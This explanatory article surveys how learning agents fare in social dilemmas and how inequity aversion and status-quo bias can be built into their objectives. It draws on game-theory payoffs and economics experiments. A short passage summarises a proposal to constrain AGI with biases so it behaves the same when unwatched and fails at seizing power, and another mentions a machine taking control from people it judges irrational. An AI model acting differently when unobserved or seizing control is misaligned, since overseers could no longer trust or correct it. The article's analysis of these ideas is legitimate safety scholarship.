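# Building human biases such as inequity aversion and status-quo bias into the objectives of artificial agents

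## Social dilemmas, learning agents and their objectives

People often cooperate even when it goes against their narrow self-interest. Farmers maintain shared irrigation systems, neighbours stock a common food store, and fishing communities leave enough fish to breed. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) cites decades of fieldwork and laboratory experiments in which people sustained such arrangements, although theories in which everyone maximises their own payoff predict that they collapse. Software agents that learn by trial and error to maximise their own payoff usually fare worse. For example, when several of them share a simulated orchard, they tend to strip it bare.

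Some researchers attribute people's success in social dilemmas to traits that economists and psychologists have documented as departures from self-interest or consistent choice, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes or an attachment to the status quo. They have built these traits into their agents' objectives. Whether artificial agents should have them is partly a question of values and partly a technical question, which starts with why agents without them fail.

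### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives

In a social dilemma, each party has something to gain by defecting (acting selfishly) or something to fear from cooperating, yet all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. In the best-known case, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) and are negative because they represent prison sentences. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

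| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Row defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defecting is therefore one point better whatever the column player does. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets −2, although each would have got −1 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

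Two separate motives drive that result. One is greed, since defecting against a cooperator yields a better payoff (0) than cooperating with one (−1). The other is fear, since defecting against a defector yields a better payoff (−2) than cooperating with one (−3). *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) counts a game as a social dilemma if at least one of these motives is present and three further conditions hold. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection, better than being exploited, and better than an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.

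In Stag Hunt, the only motive to defect is fear that the other player will. In Leibo and colleagues' version, two cooperators get 4 each, a lone defector 3, two defectors 1 each and a lone cooperator nothing, so a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect. Chicken leaves only greed as a motive, since two cooperators get 3 each, a lone defector 4, a lone cooperator 1 and two defectors nothing. The best reply to a defector is therefore to cooperate, and learning agents do learn this. In the experiments of *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), one of two simple learners playing Chicken came to always defect and the other to always cooperate, and small differences in their starting parameters determined which one defected. With the payoffs above, such a pair averages 2.5 each, less than the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

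### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy's parameters (in larger games, the weights of a neural network) so as to raise the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward:

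R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. At 0.96, the value Foerster and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a reward seventeen steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Researchers often multiply the return by (1 − γ), so that a reward of −2 at every step forever gives a normalized return of −2.

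Many of the agents in this literature learn by policy gradient. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy and then, for each action it took, compares the return that followed with a baseline b(s), an estimate of what usually follows from that state. If the return beat the baseline, the update makes the action more likely. If it fell short, the action becomes less likely. In symbols, the direction of the update is

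E[ Σ_t γ^t (R_t − b(s_t)) ∇ log π(u_t | s_t) ]

where u_t is the action at step t and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would make that action more probable. The baseline leaves the average direction alone and cuts the noise.

When two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each remembering only the last round, cooperating can be in an agent's own interest. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move), constant cooperation yields −1 per round. Constant defection yields 0 once and −2 thereafter, a discounted average of −1.92 per round at γ = 0.96. But if the partner always defects, defecting is the best response. Mutual tit-for-tat and mutual defection are both equilibria of the repeated game, and which one the agents reach depends on how they learn.

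Independent learners reach the bad equilibrium, in which both defect. Each agent treats its partner as part of the environment, and early in training the partner acts more or less at random, so its next move hardly depends on what the agent has just done. Defecting therefore earns an extra point on every step. Both agents learn to defect, and then neither gains by changing alone. Foerster and colleagues' independent learners finished at −1.98 per round.

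Their own method, LOLA, reached −1.06. A LOLA agent still maximises its own payoff, but it accounts for how its behaviour will change what the partner learns next. A selfish objective therefore does not by itself rule out cooperation, which matters for any argument that agents need a different objective. However, LOLA in its basic form requires access to the partner's policy parameters. In the Coin Game, a harder test described below, agents that had to estimate those parameters cooperated less reliably.

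### Rewards, utilities and losses

Designers can change what an agent pursues through its reward, utility function or loss. A reward is the number the agent receives at each step. A utility function, a term from economics, assigns a value to a whole outcome from one party's perspective, and the outcome may include what others receive. A loss is the quantity that a training procedure minimizes. For a policy-gradient learner, the simplest loss is the negative of the expected return.

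The extrinsic reward is the payoff an agent receives from the environment. An agent trained on this reward alone is trained to maximise only its own payoff, which is what "purely rational" means here. An intrinsic reward is a term the designer adds to the extrinsic reward. It changes which behaviour the update reinforces, and so what the agent learns to pursue, without changing the resources available in the environment.

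Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained one set of agents on the sum of both players' rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this objective would make mutual cooperation worth −2 to each player, one-sided defection −3 and mutual defection −4. Cooperating would then be the better reply to either move, so the new objective removes the dilemma for the agents, although the prison sentences stay the same.

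A biased objective is a reward, utility or loss function that the designer has altered to reproduce a documented way in which people depart from maximising their own payoff or from choosing consistently. Inequity aversion began as a utility function and is given to learning agents as an intrinsic reward, whereas the status-quo loss adds a term to the training objective and leaves the environment's reward unchanged.

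### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Because real cooperation is rarely a single move, Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma, in which cooperating and defecting are courses of behaviour spread over many steps. To test whether a game qualifies, they sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones, play them against each other, tabulate the average long-run payoffs, and check that the table satisfies the conditions for a social dilemma. Sorting the policies takes judgement, since cooperativeness comes in degrees and researchers have to set the thresholds. For larger groups, researchers draw a Schelling diagram, which shows how a player's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting vary with the number of other players who cooperate.

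Three such games recur in this literature.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the partner's coins alone. When both agents grab everything, each can expect to gain half a point per coin from its own pickups and lose half a point from its partner's, for a net of zero. When each takes only its own colour, each averages half a point per coin. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) gives −0.5 for the greedy case, which does not follow from these rules if the two agents share the pickups evenly. As *LOQA* (2024) makes clear, the game is harder to learn than the matrix version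 because an agent must learn to take coins at all before it can learn which ones to leave.

Cleanup and Harvest involve larger groups. In the versions Hughes and colleagues use, five agents move on a grid. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window of squares and earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field some distance from a river. Waste builds up in the river and slows their growth, and beyond a certain level none grow. Every episode starts just past that level, so no agent can collect apples until one leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning itself earns no reward, and any agent in the field can collect the apples that grow as a result. This is a public goods dilemma, in which individuals must give up some reward of their own to provide something that everyone shares.

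In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. An empty spot refills with probability 0.05 per step if three or more apples are close by, 0.02 if there are two, and 0.005 if there is one. If the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Harvest is therefore a commons dilemma, in which each agent does best in the short run by eating fast but the group does best if its members hold back.

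In both games, each agent can also punish others with a fining beam. A hit takes 1 from the user's score and 50 from the target's. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original Harvest with a time-out beam instead, which removed the target from the game for 25 steps and deducted nothing from anyone's score. Some recent work still uses this version. The two versions can give different results for the same agents, because a time-out also reduces the number of agents harvesting.

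### Measuring how a group does

A single agent's score tells little about its group, so Perolat and colleagues proposed several measures. Collective return (they call it efficiency) adds up the returns of all agents over an episode and divides by the episode's length. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. For N agents with returns R_1 to R_N,

E = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j|) / (2N Σ_i R_i)

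With five agents, E is 1 if they all eat equally and 0.2 if one eats everything. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that eats steadily through a 1,000-step episode scores around 500, while one that empties the orchard early scores far lower. The time-out version of Harvest adds a fourth measure, peace, which is higher when fewer agents are sitting out a penalty.

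Each measure misleads on its own. Five agents with one apple each have perfect equality, even though the group has collected very few apples. The equality formula also assumes positive returns, and a few fines of 50 can push returns below zero, where its result means little.

### What own-payoff learners do

Independent learners trained only on their own payoffs usually fail in these games. Hughes and colleagues found that such learners reached no socially beneficial outcome in either Cleanup or Harvest. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, they picked up coins of both colours indiscriminately. In *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026), independent learners also failed in unequal variants of the Coin Game and Harvest, where agents differ in their rewards or abilities.

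*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a fast reimplementation of several of these games, shows the size of the shortfall most clearly. It compares agents trained on their own reward, on a common reward, and on mixtures in which another agent's reward is weighted at some fraction of their own. The figures are mean returns.

| Game | Own reward only | Others' reward at half weight | Common reward |
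|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |

The reasons to defect differ from game to game. Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagrams show fear in the Coin Game and Harvest, and greed in Cleanup. On Harvest's open map, one defector is enough to ruin the other agents by eating the last apple in each patch. In Cleanup, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, but once enough others are cleaning, an agent does better by staying in the field.

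Learning agents do not always fail in social dilemmas, however. Leibo and colleagues found that agents in an apple-gathering game learned to attack each other when apples were scarce, but did so much less when apples were plentiful. In Perolat and colleagues' Harvest game, the number of apples gathered fell to less than half of what the agents had collected by moving at random, then recovered to slightly above that level. The recovery came from conflict, as the agents learned to knock each other out with the time-out beam, which left fewer of them eating at any one time. An agent alone in the orchard learned to harvest sustainably, so the failure came from the interaction between agents rather than an inability to learn restraint.

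Replacing selfish rewards with a common reward works very well in the Coin Game and Harvest. In Cleanup, however, agents that gave others' rewards half weight earned nearly twice as much as agents with a fully common reward. When everyone receives the same signal, an agent can hardly tell which of its own actions helped, and it can idle while others clean. Hughes and colleagues add that in realistic settings the designer may not have access to the whole group's reward, for example for privacy reasons.

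## When a departure from self-interest is a bias

A bias is a departure from some standard, and writers on artificial agents use at least three. If the standard is self-interest, anyone who gives up money for another person's sake is biased. If it is consistency, a person is biased if their choice changes when only the wording of the problem or the starting point has changed. Some writers take working a problem out in full as the standard, and call the rules of thumb that people use instead biases. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) defines a cognitive bias as the gap between rational behaviour and behaviour that rests on such shortcuts. Yet one of its examples is turning down an unfair offer of money, which may not be a shortcut.

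### Unusual tastes, inconsistency and shortcuts

An agent that cares about other people's payoffs departs from self-interest, but its preferences can still be consistent. Suppose an agent scores each outcome by taking its own payoff and subtracting 0.6 times the gap between its payoff and its partner's. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt use a similar formula, with separate weights for being behind and being ahead. An outcome where both get five coins scores 5, one where both get four scores 4, and one where the agent gets six and its partner gets none scores 2.4. The agent therefore prefers four coins each to six for itself and none for its partner, whereas an agent that maximised only its own payoff would prefer the six. Because every outcome has a single score, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and rewording the outcomes makes no difference. Inequity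 aversion in this form is a consistent preference, and many people would call it a value.

Guilt aversion can be consistent too. A guilt-averse agent might give five coins to a partner who expects five and two to a partner who expects two, because it cares about the partner's expectations as well as the coins.

An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) recount in *The Reversal Test*, illustrates inconsistency. Subjects considered a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 percent chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, and only 22 percent chose the one under which 400 people would certainly die. Changing "saved"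 to "die" moved the reference point against which people count gains and losses, from a baseline in which everyone dies to one in which everyone lives.

Whether loss aversion is consistent depends on whether the reference point stays fixed. An agent that always measures from the same point, and weighs a lost coin twice as heavily as a gained one, has unusual but consistent preferences. If the reference point moves with the wording or the starting position, so do the agent's choices. Status-quo bias results when the reference point is the present state. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so someone who gives losses extra weight tends to stay wherever they start.

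Even that need not be a contradiction. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) points out that a person can prefer x to y when x is the status quo and y to x when y is, without ever holding both preferences at once. Bostrom and Ord also allow that people who refuse to swap a mug they have just received may have grown fond of it, which is not irrational.

Shortcuts should be judged differently, by how well they work in the situations where people use them, given the effort they save. Nebel, for example, takes the same cycle route to a given place each time because working out a new one takes effort, though the route may not be the shortest or the most pleasant. Sticking with the last choice saves effort in the same way, so status-quo bias can be a shortcut as well as an inconsistency.

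### Three hard cases

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. An agent that maximises its own payoff accepts an offer of two coins out of ten. The inequity-averse agent above rejects it, because a split of two against eight scores 2 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.6, while both getting nothing scores 0. Fabi and Hagendorff treat rejection as a bias, though a possibly useful one, since punishing unfair members of a group may have made evolutionary sense. Rejection does not violate the standard of consistency. It can even be selfish, if the responder expects to meet the same proposer again and wants better offers, or it can be a habit learned among acquaintances and applied to a stranger.

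Suppose a customer stays on an electricity plan that costs £100 a year more than an otherwise identical one, even though switching is free. Nebel's check for status-quo bias is whether she would still prefer her plan if she learned that she was not on it. If she would not, her choice depends on which plan she started with, and staying costs her £100 a year. But if comparing plans would take her a whole weekend, not comparing them may be a sensible rule.

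If switching costs £150, staying for one more year is cheaper, and an own-payoff maximiser would stay too. Over five years, however, switching saves £500, so the cost no longer justifies staying. An agent that stays because its reward includes an accurate switching cost has no status-quo bias.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord define status-quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, and they propose a test for it. If someone believes that raising some quantity, such as human intelligence, would make things worse overall, the test is to ask them whether lowering it would also make things worse. Someone who says yes is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, better than any level slightly above or below it. Only a few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were among them, and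 the person needs to explain why it is. Failure to explain this is a reason to suspect bias, but does not prove it.

Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of explanation for why keeping a quantity at its current level might be justified. Evolution may have tuned the quantity, as it probably did the ratio of heart size to body size. The burden of making the change may outweigh the benefit. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people as they are. The risks may outweigh the likely gains. Or the benefits may go to people who would not otherwise have existed, and some ethical theories do not count such benefits.

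Judgements about costs and risks may themselves reflect status-quo bias, so Bostrom and Ord add a second test. In it, a poison enters the water supply and dulls everyone's mind, and a permanent gene therapy exactly offsets the damage. Most people would welcome the therapy. Years later the poison begins to clear, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. But a person who welcomes the therapy and lets the poison clear has accepted the same result that enhancement would have produced without the poison, and so has a strong reason to support enhancement.

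Inequity aversion can pass the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord note that when a person is at the average level of welfare, making them either better or worse off makes society less equal, so equality is at a local optimum. The same is true of the inequity-averse agent above when it divides ten coins. It scores 5 for an even split, 4.8 if it takes a sixth coin and 2.8 if it gives one up. It opposes change in both directions for a reason that doesn't depend on where it started.

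Nebel objects that a preference can depend on the status quo and still be rational. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with something as good or better. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Job still has reason to wish the first ones had lived. In the same way, someone might reasonably oppose both raising and lowering intelligence because either would damage an existing way of life.

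Nebel calls this a partial rescue, since the benefits of a change may still outweigh the loss, and he does not try to prove Cohen's principle. He also does not think that being the status quo is in itself a reason for anything. If a genie offered to switch Britain to driving on the right without expense or disruption, the fact that people now drive on the left would be no reason to refuse. His defence could therefore cover an agent that protects a thriving orchard, but not one that repeats a move only because it made that move last time.

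### Values or errors

A designer who wants to copy what makes people cooperative, or to build a system that serves them, has to decide which of people's departures from rationality express values and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing behaviour is not enough to decide this. They make this argument against inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward function from their behaviour.

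They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, together with a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, where

p(R) = π

Any reward function R is compatible with the person's policy π, because some planner produces π whatever R is. The person might want nothing and act by reflex, want exactly what they do and plan perfectly, or hate everything they do and always pick the worst action available. More observation would not help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

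Occam's razor, choosing the simplest explanation that fits, does not single out the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both p and R. By that measure, the absurd explanations are among the simplest, since each needs little more than the policy. They conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer, arguing informally that it must also specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and for wine. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation gives one that is about as simple, in which the person wants the opposite. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language.

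In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer of two coins may value equality and be acting competently, or may want only money and be making a mistake. If the responder gives the same answer after an experimenter rewords the offer, that is evidence of a value only to someone who already assumes that values stay fixed when the wording changes and mistakes do not. Consistency is a reasonable standard, but the experimenter has to assume it rather than infer it from the responses.

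People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They also conclude that designers will have to build in some of these assumptions. One approach they find promising starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the observed behaviour.

Another reply is to look inside the agent. In one example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but a program that uses the cards looks different from one that uses Bob's behaviour, as long as its variables mean what their names suggest. Looking inside helps a designer more with an artificial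 agent than with a person, because the designer wrote the agent's reward. However, it does not show whether the human trait behind that reward was a value or an error. Getting this wrong could be serious, because a machine that tried to satisfy the preferences of people it judged irrational could have reason to take control away from them.

### Where a bias can sit in an agent

A designer can put a bias, such as a reluctance to change course, in the reward, in the training loss alone, or in the rule the agent uses to choose its actions.

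- **In the reward:** The designer subtracts a little from the reward whenever the agent switches actions. Keeping to one course then earns a higher return, and the better the agent is at maximising its return, the more reliably it will avoid needless switching. Designers usually put inequity aversion here.
- **In the training loss only:** The status-quo loss of Badjatiya and colleagues is a term that makes the agent weigh an imagined run in which everyone repeats their last action. The term has no further effect once training ends, but the habits it produced remain. Further training without it could wear them away.
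- **In the action rule:** The agent trains on its own payoff as usual, then follows an added rule to repeat its last action unless it estimates that switching would gain more than some margin. The estimates themselves are unbiased, so deleting the rule restores the original behaviour at once, whether the designer deletes it or an agent that can edit its own code does.

In ordinary play, the three agents might be hard to tell apart. Their behavior would differ if someone retrained them on the extrinsic reward alone or removed the added rule.

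### Broad proposals to copy human biases

Some researchers, including Fabi and Hagendorff, have called for copying human biases much more widely, mainly because mental shortcuts can work well. People have to learn from little data in a changing world, and they often do well by ignoring most of the information available. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit the noise in its training data and then predict badly, whereas a crude rule makes errors of its own but is less easily misled by noise. In one comparison they cite, a rule that relied on the most recent data predicted flu better than Google Flu Trends, which used 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries. In another, a spam filter did better on small, skewed datasets after its designers built in two human habits of inference, including treating "if a, then b" as though it also meant "if b, then a".

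Fabi and Hagendorff accept that complex methods work better in stable settings such as chess and Go. They also found very few systems with deliberately added cognitive biases, so most of their evidence compares simple rules with machine learning instead of combining the two. That evidence is about prediction and gives little support to inequity aversion, which adds a consideration to a decision instead of simplifying it. They make a separate, more tentative case for social traits such as fairness and reciprocity, suggesting uses in human-like avatars and in training for negotiations. They also propose biasing the training data for ethical ends, for instance by training self-driving cars only on data from careful drivers, but this would leave the objective unchanged.

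In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose using human limits to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer. They would keep an AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, at or below human level by restricting its memory, speed and software. They also list 14 human biases that might help. Status-quo bias would make the system favor inaction, and omission bias would make it rate harmful actions far below doing nothing. Conservatism would keep its initial values in place. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to misjudge how their plans will go, would spoil any attempt to seize power. The spotlight effect would make the system overestimate how many people were watching, so it would behave much the same whether or not anyone was.

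Trazzi and Yampolskiy tested none of this, and they give only a one-line rationale for each bias. Several of the biases could just as easily do harm. Conservatism preserves bad initial values as well as good ones, and a system that misjudges its plans will also misjudge the safe ones. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of these biases can lead to irrational behaviour, and they urge caution in using them. They add that a system this heavily constrained might not be generally intelligent, and that the design offers no way to build a safe system more capable than people.

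## Inequity aversion as a utility function

Inequity aversion has an exact formula and decades of experiments behind it, whereas most proposals to copy human biases are only sketches. Fehr and Schmidt devised the formula to explain why people give up money to avoid an unequal outcome in some experimental games but take whatever they can get in others.

### What people do in bargaining games

In the ultimatum game, most people offer close to an even split. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, reviewed experiments from several countries and found that roughly 60 to 80 percent of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent of the money. Only about 3 percent of offers were below a fifth, and almost none were above half. Responders often rejected low offers, and the lower the offer, the more often they rejected it. The pattern persisted in Indonesia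 when the sum was three months of the subjects' income.

Generous offers alone do not show that proposers care about equality, because a selfish proposer who expects responders to reject low offers will also avoid making them. The dictator game removes that motive because one player divides the money and the other has to accept the result. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, 60 percent gave something but less than half, and 20 percent gave half. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, about 40 percent gave nothing and 40 percent gave half.

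Responders may dislike the unequal outcome or resent the person who proposed it. Blount tested this by letting a random device make some of the offers. Some responders still rejected unequal offers from the device, which suggests that they disliked the inequality itself. But responders demanded significantly more when a person had chosen the offer, so resentment matters too.

The strength of these reactions varies between societies. Roth and colleagues found higher rejection rates in Slovenia and the United States than in Japan and Israel. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) compared 15 societies, from American undergraduates to hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, the Arctic and Africa. It used a model with a single adjustable weight to test whether differences in inequality aversion alone could explain the large variation in behaviour. Most of the model's predictions held.

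### The formula, term by term

For two players, where x_i is player i's own payoff and x_j is the other's, Fehr and Schmidt's utility is

U_i = x_i − α_i max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The first term is the player's own payoff. The second subtracts α (alpha) for every unit by which the player is behind, and is zero otherwise. The third subtracts β (beta) for every unit by which the player is ahead. In a group of n players, the player compares itself with each of the others and averages the results:

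U_i = x_i − (α_i / (n−1)) Σ_{j≠i} max(x_j − x_i, 0) − (β_i / (n−1)) Σ_{j≠i} max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Dividing by n − 1 keeps the dislike of inequality from growing with group size. The player ignores inequality among the others.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, which rules out anyone who minds being ahead more than being behind. They based this on work by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, whose subjects ranked pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person. The subjects strongly disliked being behind, and many also disliked being ahead, though less strongly.

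Fehr and Schmidt also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. The lower limit excludes people who enjoy being ahead. They think such people exist, but argue that they would hardly change the outcome of these games. The upper limit excludes people who would throw away a dollar to shrink their lead by a dollar. A player who is ahead with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, since the gift costs one dollar and narrows the gap by two.

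α has no upper limit. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars. When α = 4, that minimum is $1.25.

### When a responder rejects

Let the sum be 1 and the responder's share s. If s is below half, the proposer is ahead by 1 − 2s, so accepting gives the responder a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting gives both players nothing, for a utility of 0. The responder therefore accepts if

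s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

At α = 1 the smallest acceptable share is one third. As α grows, this threshold approaches half but never reaches it. An offer of half or more is always acceptable, because a responder with β below 1 would rather be ahead by any amount than have both players get nothing.

Fehr and Schmidt chose a set of player types to match the rejections and offers that experimenters had observed.

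| Assumed share of people | α | β | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | any |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 33% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 44% |

Even a wholly selfish proposer facing this population should offer a third of the money. Nine in ten responders accept, and the proposer then keeps two thirds, for an average of 60 percent. Offering 44 percent, which everyone accepts, leaves the proposer 56 percent. Offering a quarter leaves only 45 percent on average, because four in ten responders refuse.

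The formula predicts behavior less well in the dictator game. It implies that a dictator with β above 0.5 gives half and one with β below 0.5 gives nothing, yet most of Forsythe's subjects gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt point out that the problem disappears if each extra dollar of advantage reduces utility more than the one before, but they kept the linear version for simplicity.

The formula also fails to capture how people divide losses. Subtracting ten dollars from both players' payoffs leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the formula ranks the ways of splitting a ten-dollar loss exactly as it ranks the ways of splitting a ten-dollar gain. But *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that dictators leave significantly more to the other player when dividing losses than when dividing gains, and that responders demand more.

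### How large the two weights are

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. Giving more precise estimates more weight, they put the average α at 0.467 (95 percent interval 0.302 to 0.642) and the average β at 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). A responder with the average α would reject offers below about 24 percent of the total.

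These averages agree with the assumption that α is at least β, but many of the underlying estimates do not. β was at least as large as α in 83 of the 140 cases with estimates of both weights, and 57 of the 145 estimates of α were zero or negative. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of publication bias, but correcting for it anyway reversed the order of the averages, with α at 0.340 and β at 0.400.

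The estimates also depend heavily on the task. The mean α was 0.63 in games where the other player's moves affected the outcome, compared with 0.12 when one person chose between ways of dividing money. The pattern was reversed for β, which averaged 0.11 in games and 0.31 in individual choices. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that in games α also captures reciprocity, the wish to repay unkind treatment, which fits Blount's result. A designer who took α from ultimatum experiments would therefore give an agent some of people's resentment as well as their dislike of inequality.

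Most of the studies used college students, and the averages hide large differences between people. Still, in *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude from a broader review that a large majority of people care about others' payoffs in some way.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with inequity-averse players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, the players' payoffs differ only when one defects (0) and the other cooperates (−3). Applying the formula gives the row player these utilities:

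| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | −1 | −3 − 3α |
| Row defects | −3β | −2 |

If the column player cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when −1 ≥ −3β, that is, when β is at least 1/3. This threshold is the gain from exploiting a cooperator (1) divided by the resulting gap between the players' payoffs (3), so it depends on the payoffs. The average β in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis happens to be almost exactly 1/3.

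If the column player defects, the row player gets −3 − 3α by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so defecting is better whatever the weights. If both players have β above 1/3, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, which makes the game a coordination problem like Stag Hunt. If only one player does, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. In Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, 40 percent of people have β above 1/3, so only 16 percent of random pairs could sustain cooperation.

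Mutual cooperation is also the riskier of the two equilibria. Suppose a player thinks its partner equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating then gives an average of −2 − 1.5α, and defecting gives −1 − 1.5β. Cooperating is better only if

β > α + 2/3

The assumption that α is at least β makes this impossible. With both weights at 0.6, as in the example agent from the previous section, a player needs to be about 78 percent sure that its partner will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. Raising α to 1 increases that to 83 percent, because being exploited then lowers the player's utility more. If two agents start out choosing at random, as untrained agents roughly do, defecting therefore has the higher expected utility for both, whatever weights they have within the model's limits.

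Having the players move in turn can solve this problem. A second mover who sees the first player's choice and has β above 1/3 will copy it, so even a selfish first mover does best to cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who moved at the same time.

Punishment can also solve the free-rider problem. In public goods experiments, players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Across the studies Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73 percent of subjects contributed nothing in the final round. But when Fehr and Gächter let groups of four pay to fine one another, about 80 percent contributed everything. Punishment makes a high α useful because a player who has one will pay to fine a free rider if the fine is large enough, and the threat persuades selfish players to contribute.

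Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61.1 percent of random groups of four could sustain full cooperation in this way, while fewer than 3 percent could under typical payoffs without fines. The first figure assumes that the people who most dislike being behind also strongly dislike being ahead, as their table of types shows. Nunnari and Pozzi found almost no correlation (0.04) between the weights on these two dislikes. If the traits are independent, fewer people have both, and fewer groups would include the players needed to sustain cooperation.

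### Rival formulas

Bolton and Ockenfels proposed a similar model in which people compare their payoff with the group's average instead of with each member's payoff. Someone with 5 coins, in a group where the others have 0 and 10, has exactly the average, so the inequality doesn't bother them. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, that person dislikes both gaps. Fehr and Schmidt object that comparison with the average cannot explain why cooperators punish free riders rather than fellow cooperators, since fining either would lower the average equally. They add that in Bolton and Ockenfels's model dictators never give exactly half, because small departures from equality barely reduce their utility.

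Charness and Rabin put weights directly on the other player's payoff:

U_i = (1 − w) x_i + w x_j

Here w equals ρ when player i is ahead and σ when it is behind. Collins shows in *Distribution* that this is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with β = ρ and α = −σ. This form has the advantage that σ can naturally be positive. A player with positive σ values the other's gain even when behind, so it prefers getting 5 while the other gets 9 to both getting 5, whereas an inequity-averse player, with positive α, prefers the equal outcome. In the individual choices that Nunnari and Pozzi reviewed, the median α was −0.07, which corresponds to a σ of 0.07.

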